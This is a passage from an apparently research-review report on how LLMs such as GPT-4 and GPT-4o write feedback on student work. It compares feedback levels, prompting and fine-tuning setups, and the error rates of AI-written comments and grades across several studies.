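In comments on 103 project proposals, Dai and colleagues (2024) found far more process feedback than the Munich researchers did, although one of their two models was also a version of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues report these results from the study:

| Writer | Comments with feed up | Comments with process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 97% |
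| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 55% |
| Instructors | 6% | 80% |

GPT-4 included process feedback in 97% of these comments but in only 60% of the Munich ones. The kind of work explains part of this gap. A proposal describes what students plan to do and why, so there is a process to discuss, and nearly every plan could be better. In the Munich exam, 48% of the answers were correct, and a correct multiple-choice answer leaves little to improve.

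A second reason is that the comments covered different amounts of work. In Dai and colleagues' study, a comment could discuss five aspects of a proposal, such as its goals and its benefits for a business, while a Munich comment discussed one short exam task. One passage at a given level is enough for the whole comment to count, so presence rises with the amount of work a comment covers.

Suppose someone joined five Munich comments into one. If each had a 60% chance of containing process feedback, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. That is slightly more than the 97% for the proposals, without any change in what GPT-4 wrote. The share with self-regulation feedback would rise from 21% to 69% (1 − 0.79⁵). The true increases would be smaller because the chances wouldn't be independent, since some students' answers invite more advice than others'.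 Even so, the difference between 60% and 97% is not enough to conclude that GPT-4 was better at process feedback in one course than in the other.

The coding rules also differed. Dai and colleagues' coders could give a comment several labels, whereas in the Munich study a passage that explained an error and also suggested a strategy could get only one. However, the Munich definition of process feedback was broad, and a stricter one might have made the gap even wider.

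Comparisons within Dai and colleagues' study avoid most of these difficulties, because the instructors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all commented on the same proposals. The instructors included process feedback more often than GPT-3.5 and less often than GPT-4. But they often didn't comment on all five aspects, which gave them fewer chances to include it. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from commenting on every aspect, rather than from a greater tendency to give advice on how to carry out a project.

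Researchers also disagree about whether process feedback from LLMs is common. Herklotz and colleagues cite an earlier paper from 2023 by Dai's team as evidence that both people and LLMs write mostly about the task and very little about the process. Campus Morning Mail's *Feedback for students* quotes the same team's surprise at the "considerable" amount of process feedback from ChatGPT. Both may be right, since process feedback can occur in most comments and still make up little of the text, as it did in Munich.

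### Goals and next steps

The largest difference in Dai and colleagues' results is in feed up. GPT-4 included it in 97 of the 103 comments, the instructors in six and GPT-3.5 in none.

Such a sharp jump from one model to the next may reflect format more than teaching skill. The researchers asked for comments on five aspects of the marking rubric. A model that begins each paragraph by restating what a good proposal should do would get credit for feed up nearly every time, while one that goes straight to its verdict would never get it. The instructors may have skipped the goals because their students already had the rubric. Restating a goal can still help a student who has misread it, but some students will probably learn nothing new from a sentence repeated in 97 comments.

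GPT-4's comments for another course show how a model can cover the goal but give students little they can use. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Feedback for Formative Assessment in Higher Education*, Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-0613, the same version as in Munich, on work from a 2023 web development course at Griffith University in Australia. Students demonstrated their code to a small group, reviewed one another's demonstrations and then wrote a short reflection on the reviews they had received. GPT-4 marked a sample of these reviews and reflections rather than the students' code. It did this later, so the students never saw its comments.

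Li and colleagues used Hattie and Timperley's three questions to describe sample feedback, but didn't count how often each question or level occurred. They conclude that GPT-4 helped students understand the objectives and their own performance, and suggested improvements. The comment they print for a student with full marks covers only the objectives and the student's performance. It goes through the criteria, confirms that the reflection is longer than 40 words, adds up the marks and ends with "Well done!" It suggests no next step, such as a harder question to ask a classmate about their code.

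The prompt explains a lot of this. It told GPT-4 to act as an automated marker and return a table of scores, so GPT-4 mostly wrote justifications for marks. Still, the teachers had written nothing on the work that got full marks, perhaps because they had so much to mark. A student with full marks would have learned a little more from GPT-4's comment than from no comment.

The teachers wrote comments mainly when they took marks off, and some of those comments gave more guidance than GPT-4's. When one student's reflection had no plan for improvement, the teacher asked the student to think about how to improve in response to the reviews, which is feedback about self-regulation. GPT-4 wrote that the reflection followed the guiding questions and was well over 40 words long. It had given the reflection full marks, so there was less reason for its comment to include suggestions.

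In the Trento study, almost every comment contained advice on the assignment itself. The models differed more in how often they gave advice for later work, criticised the content of the lesson or asked the group a question:

| Model (September 2024) | Advice for future learning | Criticism of content | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 63% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 71% | 14% | 29% |
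| GPT-4o | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Mistral Large | 63% | 86% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 86% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 63% | 23% |
| Qwen2 72B | 43% | 86% | 29% |

These figures are only a rough guide because of the problems with GPT-4o's coding. But all seven models asked few questions, and a question is one of the simplest ways to make students examine their own work. Gemini asked one group how they planned to use students' feedback when assessing the lesson. The group would have to work out the answer, whereas most of the advice that Agostini and Picasso quote specifies what the groups should change.

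### Teachers rarely write about self-regulation either

Self-regulation feedback is also scarce when people give it. Hattie has compared the levels of feedback in several studies of ordinary classrooms. In one, which he published with Masters in 2011, an observer at the back of the room typed up everything that happened, paying special attention to two nearby students. The researchers then identified each time either student received feedback. Van den Bergh and colleagues (2010) studied 32 middle-school teachers.

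These studies counted pieces of feedback, not characters of text. To compare them with Munich, one can count each of the six categories once for every comment that contains it. That makes 3.8 pieces of feedback per comment on average:

| | Task | Process | Self-regulation | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Munich, share of text | 77% | 16% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4 in Munich, share of pieces | 61% | 16% | 6% | 18% |
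| 18 high-school classes (2011) | 59% | 25% | 2% | 14% |
| 32 middle-school teachers (2010) | 51% | 42% | 2% | 5% |

The second row depends on dividing task feedback into three categories. If these counted as one, self-regulation would make up about 8% of the pieces. By any of these counts, self-regulation made up at least as large a share of GPT-4's feedback as of the teachers'. The teachers gave relatively more feedback on the process, especially in the middle schools. But they were talking to students who were still working, when advice about a strategy is most natural, while GPT-4 was commenting on finished answers.

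Written comments on long pieces of work are a closer comparison. *A case study of the use of the Hattie and Timperley feedback* (Lipsch-Wijnen and Dirkx, 2022) analysed 349 comments by 22 lecturers on bachelor's theses in the Netherlands and found that most were at the task level. Yet the lecturers' institution used Hattie and Timperley's model in its training for thesis examiners, according to *Het Feedbackmodel van Hattie en Timperley in het Hoger Onderwijs* (Lipsch-Wijnen, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same comments. The lecturers understood the model well and wanted students to take a more active part in their own learning, but they found the model hard to apply.

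Lipsch-Wijnen partly blames the assessment form. Lecturers comment on the criteria in front of them, so she recommends adding explicit criteria for the process and for self-regulation. A form therefore affects a lecturer in much the same way that a prompt affects an LLM. Neither StudyLabs' prompt nor the one in Trento included a request for feedback on self-regulation, so the absence of such feedback doesn't prove that the models couldn't write it.

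Another likely reason is a lack of information. Lipsch-Wijnen's example of self-regulation feedback is to ask a student to look at their schedule again and explain why they handed in the problem statement late. Only someone who knows about the deadline can write that. GPT-4 had only an exam answer, which may be why its advice on self-regulation could be as general as "check all options". But some good questions don't require knowing the student's habits. "How could you check your choice against the data?" would suit almost anyone who chose the wrong average.

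The scarcity is therefore a general feature of feedback, not specific to LLMs. Lack of time explains it less well for LLMs, though. A teacher with 30 students may not have time to ask each one how they checked their work, while an LLM can add another sentence in almost no extra time. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human habit of commenting on the answer. None of these studies tested that explanation.

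More self-regulation feedback would not always be better. Herklotz and colleagues regard its rarity as a possible flaw because they consider this level one of the most useful, but the 2020 meta-analysis they cite didn't examine it separately. The five feedback experts whom Lipsch-Wijnen and Dirkx consulted recommended always answering all three of Hattie and Timperley's questions, but choosing the level to fit the goal of the assignment. A comment entirely at the task level may be right for a first-year student who doesn't know what a mode is.

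A stronger complaint is that the mix doesn't change as students improve. When Hattie showed teachers how much of their feedback was about the task, the teachers said it didn't suit their students, who were already working on processes and self-regulation. An LLM that receives only one answer at a time is even less likely to detect such progress. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (2025) also points out that there is little research on whether LLMs can write good feedback of this kind when asked.

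### How old the models are

By December 2026, GPT-4-0613 was three and a half years old. The models in the Trento study were at least two years old. Students today use chatbots with models several generations newer. Publication accounts for much of the delay. Herklotz and colleagues' paper appeared 22 months after the Munich exam, and Agostini and Picasso's appeared 17 months after the date of their model versions.

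Studies from the second half of 2026 also don't show how much of the feedback was at each level. Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, compared a teacher's feedback with that of o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from the first half of 2025. They measured how much students' projects improved and what students thought of the feedback. Chen and colleagues scored comments by o1, from late 2024, with a rubric that doesn't separate the levels. A comment could get full marks for guidance by suggesting another approach, which is process feedback, or by walking the student through the correct answer, which is task feedback.

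The older percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would write. Feed up went from 0% with GPT-3.5 to 94% with GPT-4, just one generation later. Newer models could also write longer comments, which would make every category appear more often even if the balance between them stayed the same.

The reasons for the gaps may change more slowly than the models. A newer LLM that receives one exam answer, a model solution and an instruction to be motivating still has no information about how the student studies and no instruction to ask about it. It might produce a question about self-checking more often than GPT-4 did, but more capable models don't necessarily produce more questions. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the Trento study and produced the fewest.

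## How prompts, examples and fine-tuning change the comments

In a test by Ippisch and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote nothing about self-regulation when given StudyLabs' standard prompt. When a new prompt asked for feedback on self-regulation, 78% of the comments included it. The share of comments that explained concepts changed little and never rose above about a quarter, whatever the prompt or fine-tuning.

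The test used a second Munich practice exam, which 25 students took at the end of the 2024/25 winter term. Ippisch and colleagues picked nine of its 32 tasks, three each on knowledge, calculation and interpretation, which gave them 179 answers. In one task, students had to say whether a boxplot is a good graph for spotting outliers. In another, they had to give a standard deviation and explain in one sentence what it means. Ippisch and colleagues collected one comment on every answer from each of five setups, so the comments from all the setups covered the same students and tasks.

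### The five setups

The benchmark was the comments that the students received from GPT-4 through StudyLabs. The "base" setup used the same prompt with the newer GPT-4o. This prompt asked the model to correct every wrong step, confirm every correct one and end with suggestions for improvement.

The zero-shot setup replaced it with a short prompt with instructions but no example. The prompt asked GPT-4o to say whether the answer was correct and why, what further explanation would help, which strategies might help the student learn, and how students could check their own learning. It didn't ask for praise. It also told the model to write at most five sentences and to work through the task step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

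Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the instructions. Ippisch and colleagues added only one, a comment from the first Munich exam.

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. Developers train a finished model further on new examples, which adjusts the numbers that determine what it writes. Ippisch and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less computing power because it keeps the original numbers fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained GPT-4o on the coded passages from the first exam, then gave the fine-tuned model the few-shot prompt.

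The table shows the share of comments that contained each category, averaged over the nine tasks, and the cost of all 179 comments:

| Category | Benchmark (GPT-4) | Base (GPT-4o) | Zero-shot (GPT-4o) | Few-shot (GPT-4o) | Fine-tuned (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | 93.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Response-oriented | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Concept-focused | 3.6% | 22.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
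| Process | 97.7% | 34.0% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Self-regulation | 33.0% | 0% | 77.8% | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| Self | 24.2% | 19.3% | 12.7% | 72.9% | 12.1% |
| Cost | not available | €0.74 | €0.53 | €0.63 | €14.56 |

Verdicts and reasons were nearly universal in every setup, so the differences lie in the other four categories.

### The best setup depends on praise

Whether praise counts toward the average affects the ranking of the fine-tuned setup as well as that of the two prompts:

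| Setup | Average of all six categories | Average without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 71% | 71% |
| Zero-shot | 67% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned | 62% | 72% |
| Benchmark | 58% | 65% |
| Base | 46% | 51% |

The fine-tuned setup is well behind few-shot prompting when praise is counted, but slightly ahead when it is not. Excluding praise also reverses the order of the few-shot and zero-shot prompts, because few-shot comments contained praise far more often than zero-shot ones (72.9% against 12.7%) and self-regulation feedback far less often (33.1% against 77.8%).

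Ippisch and colleagues preferred the zero-shot prompt, which was also the cheapest. That choice is reasonable if the comments lack feedback on self-regulation. The fine-tuned model cost 23 times as much as the few-shot one for the same number of comments. Some of that cost was presumably for training, which a larger course would pay for only once, but the fine-tuned model's comments weren't clearly better.

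### What else differed between the setups

The base setup was probably better than its results suggest. Ippisch and colleagues capped GPT-4o's comments at 300 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 words of German. The old prompt asked GPT-4o to correct or confirm every step first and make suggestions last, so the cap often cut off the suggestions, where process feedback would have appeared. The new prompts limited GPT-4o to five sentences, which fit within the cap. Much of the increase in process feedback, from 34% to 90%, may therefore have come from the comments no longer being cut off.

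The cap explains less of the jump in self-regulation feedback, because even the base comments that GPT-4o finished contained none. GPT-4 included such feedback in a third of its comments with the old prompt, and Ippisch and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was better than GPT-4o at offering it unasked. But the GPT-4 comments came from the platform, presumably without the cap, which undermines the comparison.

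The new prompt also had an advantage in the scoring, because its instructions are almost the same questions that the coders used to define the categories. Ippisch and colleagues had also tried out several wordings on 18 answers to tasks that they used again in the final test. The 77.8% therefore shows how well GPT-4o follows a list, and a sentence such as "Check your result again at the end" would be enough to meet the last item.

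The few-shot result depends on a single example. In it, a student used the mean to summarise companies' spending on promotion, although one company spent far more than the rest. The comment explains why the median is better and how to find it, then tells the student not to be discouraged and to keep going. The coders classified that ending as process feedback, but Ippisch and colleagues admit that it could also count as praise and that GPT-4o may have copied it. They chose this comment because it was the shortest of only five that contained all the desired categories. It has nine sentences, although the prompt allows five.

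The example also has no clear advice on self-regulation. The closest is a suggestion to revisit the concept and practise. A model that imitates this comment would write less about self-checking than one given only the instruction, which fits the drop from 78% to 33%. An example with a clear question about checking and no encouragement at the end might have reversed both results, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether examples help in general.

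Fine-tuning had a different problem, because it trained the model to label passages rather than write comments. Given the sentence "You correctly identified the median (b) and mode (d)", followed by a remark about the missing mean, the model had to answer "Response oriented". Ippisch and colleagues hoped that a model trained to recognise the categories would also write comments in those categories on request. They call this design unconventional and accept that it may explain the small gains. They didn't test the usual method, which is to train on good comments.

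The comments on the two Munich exams also differed greatly, and the difference is unexplained. GPT-4 wrote the original comments on both exams through StudyLabs, and the researchers used the same six categories. Yet concept-focused feedback fell from 44% of comments in the first exam to 4% in the second, while process feedback rose from 60% to 98%. The tasks were different, and the platform's prompt or the way the coders applied the categories may have changed too. Ippisch and colleagues report no kappa for the coding. The five setups can still be compared with each other because they all commented on the same answers, but any single percentage in the table could be quite different for another exam.

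### Prompts based on different theories

A prompt can also name a theory of feedback instead of listing what to include. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, had GPT-4o comment on 208 quiz answers from a graduate course on e-learning at Carnegie Mellon University. One prompt used no theory, one used Hattie and Timperley's four levels, and one used a "learner-centred" framework that emphasises encouragement, dialogue and independence. Each prompt came in two versions, with and without course slides, which made 1,248 comments. Two research assistants checked them for four components:

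| Prompt | Criticism | Strengths | Usable advice | Encourages agency | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 23% | 63% | 94% | 66% | 11% |
| No theory, with slides | 27% | 53% | 80% | 66% | 1% |
| Hattie and Timperley | 86% | 42% | 97% | 69% | 32% |
| Hattie and Timperley, with slides | 83% | 54% | 100% | 88% | 39% |
| Learner-centred | 22% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Learner-centred, with slides | 73% | 93% | 100% | 97% | 63% |

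Without slides, the Hattie and Timperley prompt made criticism far more common and mentions of strengths rarer. The learner-centred prompt made mentions of strengths more common and left the amount of criticism unchanged. Its total is high partly because the four components come from the learner-centred framework. The Hattie and Timperley prompt includes a self-regulation level, so it is surprising that it raised encouragement of agency by only three points. Encouraging agency is not quite the same as giving self-regulation feedback, but naming a level in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee much feedback of that kind.

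Cao and colleagues then had GPT-4o score each comment, turn the score into suggestions and rewrite the comment. The average share of comments with all four components rose from 28% to 98%. This gain is easy to produce when the rewriting model is told which components are missing. GPT-4o also did the second round of scoring, although the assistants checked its results.

In *Which Feedback Is More Effective?*, Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) asked teachers which theory produces better comments. They took 30 essays written for Brazil's national high school exam, which assesses five competencies, such as grammar and argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash (July 2025 version) wrote a comment on each competency of each essay under three different prompts, for a total of 450 comments. The first prompt was a plain request for clear comments with examples. The second was based on Hattie and Timperley's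 three questions, but not their levels. The third used five principles from David Nicol and Debra Macfarlane-Dick's 2006 model, which aims to help students regulate their own learning. All three prompts limited each comment to three sentences.

Five experienced teachers saw the three comments side by side, without knowing which prompt had produced which, and chose the one they thought most effective for learning. They chose the comment from the Hattie and Timperley prompt 48% of the time, the one from the Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick prompt 36% and the one from the plain prompt 16%. But they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (kappa −0.02). One teacher chose the Hattie and Timperley comment 131 times out of 150, and another only 17 times. Without the first teacher's choices, the Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick comments would have led by 42% to 38%.

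The two teachers who preferred the Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick comments also rated their own knowledge, values and skills in giving feedback most highly. Cavalcanti and colleagues conclude that teachers' "feedback literacy" shaped their choices. The evidence for this is weak because, with only five teachers, those two would be the top-scoring pair one time in ten by chance. Length could also have influenced the choices, since the Hattie and Timperley comments averaged 75 words and the plain ones 57.

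The teachers did choose theory-based comments 84% of the time, which suggests that teachers prefer the comments an LLM writes when its prompt includes a few lines of theory. But they had to choose one comment even if all three were poor, and no student used any of them. The lack of agreement is also a problem for fine-tuning an LLM on comments that teachers prefer, because the result would depend on which teachers chose the comments.

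### Giving the model more to work with

Ippisch and colleagues think concept-focused feedback stayed rare because GPT-4o had no teaching experience or course materials to show which explanation would help. They suggest supplying the materials. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) describes a common way to do this, retrieval-augmented generation, for comments by GPT-4 and LLaMA. A program splits lecture slides and readings into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds to the prompt the chunks that best match the assignment.

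Cao and colleagues' experiment only partly tests what slides add. Criticism appeared in 73% of the learner-centred comments written with slides and 22% of those written without them, but when the prompt included no theory, usable advice was less common with slides. The prompts with slides also told GPT-4o to reason step by step, so the slides may not have caused either difference. The four components also don't include explaining a concept, which slides were most likely to help with. A later experiment with 199 students by many of the same researchers, *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), can't show what slides add, because GPT-5 received the teacher's slides in both conditions and only the prompt differed.

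Another approach is to give the model better information about the student's work. In *Feedback Indicators*, Rüdian, Elsir and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 answer narrow questions about texts from a French course, such as whether the writer used a polite form of address. They wanted a later system to base its comments on the answers. Of 63 such indicators, 44 correlated at 0.5 or more with at least one of the teacher's ratings, but only about a fifth matched the criterion they were designed for. Only a few of the course's 22 students submitted texts, and the teacher rated ten criteria, so chance could produce many correlations of that size. The researchers didn't generate any comments from the indicators.

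Fine-tuning on real comments has also moved on from the Munich design. *PERSA* (2026) first trains a model to imitate a professor's comments. It then trains a second model, the reward model, on pairs of comments in which the professor wrote or preferred one. The reward model gives each comment a score r, and the probability that the professor would prefer comment A to comment B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

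If comment A scores one point higher than comment B, the predicted probability that the professor prefers A is 73%. Further training then pushes the model that writes the comments toward high-scoring ones, so it learns to write feedback rather than label it. It would probably also learn the professor's habits, and teachers seldom write about self-regulation. To get more comments at that level, someone would have to build preference pairs in which the preferred comment addresses self-regulation.

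### Unable, or not asked?

Self-regulation feedback was missing mainly because the prompts didn't ask for it. The Munich result supports this, as does a larger study from the University of Queensland, *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 329 students to three kinds of AI comments on study materials they had written, such as multiple-choice questions. Directive comments told students what to change, metacognitive comments asked them to reflect, and hybrid comments did both.

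| Suggestions in the comment | Directive | Metacognitive | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective prompts per 100 words | 0.01 | 4.45 | 2.20 |
| Instructions per 100 words | 2.91 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| Average length in words | 83 | 97 | 134 |

The separation is almost complete. The hybrid comments were longer, so they still contained about three reflective prompts and two instructions each.

However, Alsaiari and colleagues counted these prompts by looking for phrases such as "consider whether" and "how might". One metacognitive comment asked whether slight rewording could make a question clearer for people who don't know the topic. This is a suggestion about the task phrased as a question, and a student could follow it without learning to check the next question alone. So an instruction can reliably change the form of a comment but change its level much less.

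A system can also give the LLM information about how students work, which the Munich setups lacked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives an LLM a record of what each participant did while learning and asks it for short notes about that process. The prompt forbids praise, instructions and any mention of whether the answers were right.

A conversation can also reveal how someone is working. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) instructed a custom version of ChatGPT to ask users about the goal of a chart they had made, then give hints before solutions. Twenty-four students, researchers and practitioners tried both this version and plain ChatGPT-4o, for ten minutes each. They rated the custom version much higher for making them aware of their own thinking (4.16 against 2.92 out of 5) and for clarifying their goals (4.28 against 3.32). Ratings for the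 task level, the process level and next steps did not differ significantly. These ratings are users' impressions of a dialogue, but the pattern makes sense because the plain version already offered plenty of solutions.

The low rate of concept-focused feedback is harder to explain. The Munich prompt asked vaguely for "additional explanations", and GPT-4o explained concepts in only 24% of its comments. Yet GPT-4, an older model, did so in 44% of its comments on the first exam, without course materials or a specific request. LLMs can define a median, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. More likely causes are the prompt's vague wording and its five-sentence limit, which left about one sentence for each of the five requests. Course materials could still help a model choose an explanation that fits what the lecturer has taught. To separate these causes, researchers could ask explicitly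 for the idea behind the task, allow longer comments, and supply the lecture notes for only half of the answers.

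## Whether the comments are correct and fit the student

A prompt can get an LLM to explain a concept or ask how a student checked their work, but it can't guarantee that the explanation is true or that the question suits the student. Hattie and Timperley's model depends on both, because feedback can close a gap only if whoever gives it has found it, and the best level of feedback depends on what the student already understands.

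### Errors in the Munich comments

Although GPT-4 had the instructor's solutions, Herklotz and colleagues found at least one error in 167 of its 2,389 comments on the practice exam of January 2024, or 7%. Six recurring errors account for 102 of the 167 comments:

| Error | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong data | 34 | The exam had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 went back to the old one and told students that they had used the wrong table |
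| Misread a variable | 30 | GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children |
| Explained a different method | 14 | GPT-4 showed one formula for the chi-square statistic and described the steps of another |
| Treated equal amounts as different | 10 | GPT-4 objected to an answer because of the difference between 0.3021 euros and 30 cents |
| Confused two types of data | 8 | GPT-4 implied that categories without an order can have a median |
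| Misdescribed a statistic | 6 | GPT-4 implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous measurements, although it also works for ranks |

The other errors were more varied. GPT-4 misspelled German statistical terms, rejected answers that used an intermediate result the exam had supplied, and brought birds and fish into a question about owning dogs or cats.

The error about children shows how a comment can go wrong even when the model has the solution. Students had to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and from whether it had children (1 for yes, 0 for no). In the comment that Herklotz and colleagues print, GPT-4 entered a 2 for children:

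259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

The left side actually comes to 878.64. Entering a 1 gives 945.36, so GPT-4 probably copied the result from the instructor's solution and made up a false calculation for it. For chi-square, GPT-4 similarly took the formula from the solution but explained a different method. A model solution therefore seems to prevent errors in the final answer better than in the explanation, which is the part of a comment best supported by research.

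Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from false explanations that sound right. Most students know that 0.30 euros is 30 cents, and a misspelled word is only a distraction. But a first-year student has little reason to doubt a fluent, false sentence about which data can have a median. The researchers worry more about these "silent" errors because students may carry the false idea into later work. They sorted the errors by their own judgment and didn't ask students which ones they had noticed. Some of the supposedly obvious errors could also mislead students, since an unsure student who is falsely told that they used the wrong table may well believe it.

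The errors mostly affected students who needed help. Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were on incorrect answers. Overall, 11% of comments on incorrect answers were faulty, compared with less than 3% of comments on correct answers. A student with 30 wrong answers would have received about three faulty comments, and would probably have been worse at spotting them than a student who got nearly everything right.

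The 7% error rate could be too high, because Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might confuse a beginner, including single wrong words. It could also be too low, because one researcher read all the comments and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so any errors the first missed went uncounted. Two tasks produced 64 of the errors, and without them the rate would be about 4%. An instructor might have found the problems with both tasks in advance by trying the exam out on a few sample answers.

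### What a wrong verdict does to learning

Students can lose more from a wrong answer marked right than from a right answer marked wrong. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), studied the same kind of exercise as Chen and colleagues, in which students at the University of Illinois describe code in plain English. An automatic grader marked the descriptions and showed sample answers. It was a simple statistical model, not an LLM, and was about 87% accurate.

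After exclusions, the study had 29 students in interviews and 36 in an online survey. They answered practice questions with feedback, then slightly altered versions without it. For example, a "less than" sign in the code might become "greater than". To make sure that students met enough grading errors, the researchers marked two of the practice questions right and two wrong whatever the students wrote. The table shows the estimated chance of getting the altered question right:

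| Practice answer | Setting | After a correct verdict | After a false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Interview | 40% | 29% |
| Wrong | Survey | 37% | 16% |
| Right | Interview | 67% | 62% (no significant difference) |
| Right | Survey | 67% | 36% |

Students often failed to notice when the grader had wrongly accepted their answer. In the survey, students recognised a wrong answer an estimated 75% of the time when the grader marked it wrong, but only 20% of the time when the grader marked it right. The sample answers were on the screen in both cases, but many students skipped them after being marked right, and others read them and decided that their own answer was similar enough. Stronger students did no better in the survey, detecting about 18% of these errors compared with 28% for weaker students.

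When the grader rejected a right answer, students usually kept the right idea. In 22 of the 23 cases where they then got the altered question wrong, their answer still showed that they understood the code. Often they had made the answer too vague by rewording it. Students had to explain their thinking aloud in the interviews, which may have protected them from being misled by a wrong rejection. Students at home don't normally do this.

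These estimates come from a small group. Li and colleagues could not randomly assign students to write a wrong answer, so they statistically controlled for differences between students and questions. Their results also concern false verdicts, whereas many of the Munich errors were false explanations. An LLM that accepts a wrong answer usually also gives a reason, which could make the mistake even harder to notice.

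Teachers may not hear about these errors either. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes cases in which an AI grader gave points for completely wrong solutions, and notes that students rarely complain about points they didn't earn. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect overly generous grading.

### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

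The error rate in a Saudi study was only slightly lower than in Munich. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade a computer graphics exam at King Abdulaziz University in April 2026. The students had handwritten their answers in a mix of Arabic and English, and Claude worked from scans and a marking scheme. AlGhamdi checked 400 of Claude's comments and judged 380 accurate, 13 partly accurate and 7 inaccurate.

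The 5% fault rate is close to Munich's 7%, but 12 of the 20 faulty comments were about a single question that required a drawing. On the other 19 questions, about 2% of the comments had a fault. As in Munich, faults were more common where students had lost marks (7%) than where they had full marks (2%). The exams and the definitions of an error differed too much to show how much of the change is due to the model.

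AlGhamdi, who taught the course, was the only judge of the comments and may have been generous. On two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, Claude's marks barely agreed with AlGhamdi's (kappa 0.26 and 0.15). Claude had given credit for definitions that were correct but didn't address the question. Yet AlGhamdi rated all but one of the 120 comments on that group of questions as accurate. Every statement in a comment can be true even if the comment misses the main problem with the answer. Claude also gave an average of 0.68 more marks out of 20 than AlGhamdi, and leniency is more worrying than strictness if the results of Li and colleagues apply to LLMs.

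Other tests from 2026 suggest that finding a mistake is no longer the main difficulty for LLMs, at least when the mistake is isolated. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 LLMs on trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. All found nearly every error that the researchers had planted in artificial student solutions. They differed more in whether they stuck to a correct judgment when a student wrongly objected. Some also often rejected correct work, while others almost never did. Each solution contained at most one error, of one of two types, so real students' work may be harder to assess.

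A student can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The student in the bus-stop example could have chosen the median because it was the smallest option. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models detect such cases. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of the misconceptions behind right answers and accepted 94% of the sound reasoning. Two Llama models detected about as many misconceptions but accepted only 55% to 68% of the sound reasoning.

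Even Gemini's rates could cause many false alarms, because most students with a right answer have reasoned well. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 right answers rest on a misconception. At these rates, Gemini would flag 42 of them and 57 of the 950 sound ones, so most of the students it corrected would have made no mistake. Giving Gemini more time to think slightly worsened the balance between misconceptions caught and false alarms.

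Models may also diagnose less in their ordinary comments than they are capable of. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed comments on 3,041 answers from computer science courses at a Spanish university. Three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) received the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer. On answers that scored 0 to 2 out of 10, instructors pointed out a misunderstanding in 31% of their comments, and the models did so in 5% to 7%. The models mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements.

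One student may leave out the mode because they forgot it, and another because they believe it measures spread, but both would get the same comment if the feedback only lists omissions. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues identified misunderstandings by searching for words such as "incorrect" and "confus", and would miss a comment that explained a misconception in other words. The instructors' comments were also more than twice as long.

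A comment may still help a student when the diagnosis is inexact, if it covers the likely problems. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), an LLM was not very good at identifying the type of mistake in answers to a quiz question. But its comments drew on feedback that experts had written about concepts students might have missed, whichever type of mistake the LLM picked. The share of students who got the question wrong fell below 10%. The researchers compared the class with those of earlier semesters, so something other than the comments may have contributed to the drop.

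### Adapting to the draft

A correct comment can still come at the wrong time. Advice to add an example is much more useful on a first draft than the night before the deadline. Almousa and colleagues tested whether LLMs adjust their comments for timing. Their September 2026 study used 1,966 paragraphs, each with one teacher comment, from three university courses (composition, English as a second language, and fiction).

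Six LLMs commented on selected paragraphs: Mistral-7B, Mistral-24B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-70B, Gemini 2 Flash and LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching. All were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. One prompt only asked for feedback, another added definitions of the seven types of comment, and a third added examples as well. The models received far more information than GPT-4 did in Munich, including the whole essay, the assignment's marking criteria, the stage of the draft and any earlier feedback.

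Adding definitions and examples to the prompt mostly didn't help. For five of the six models, the plain prompt produced the mix of comment types closest to the teachers'. LearnLM came closest overall.

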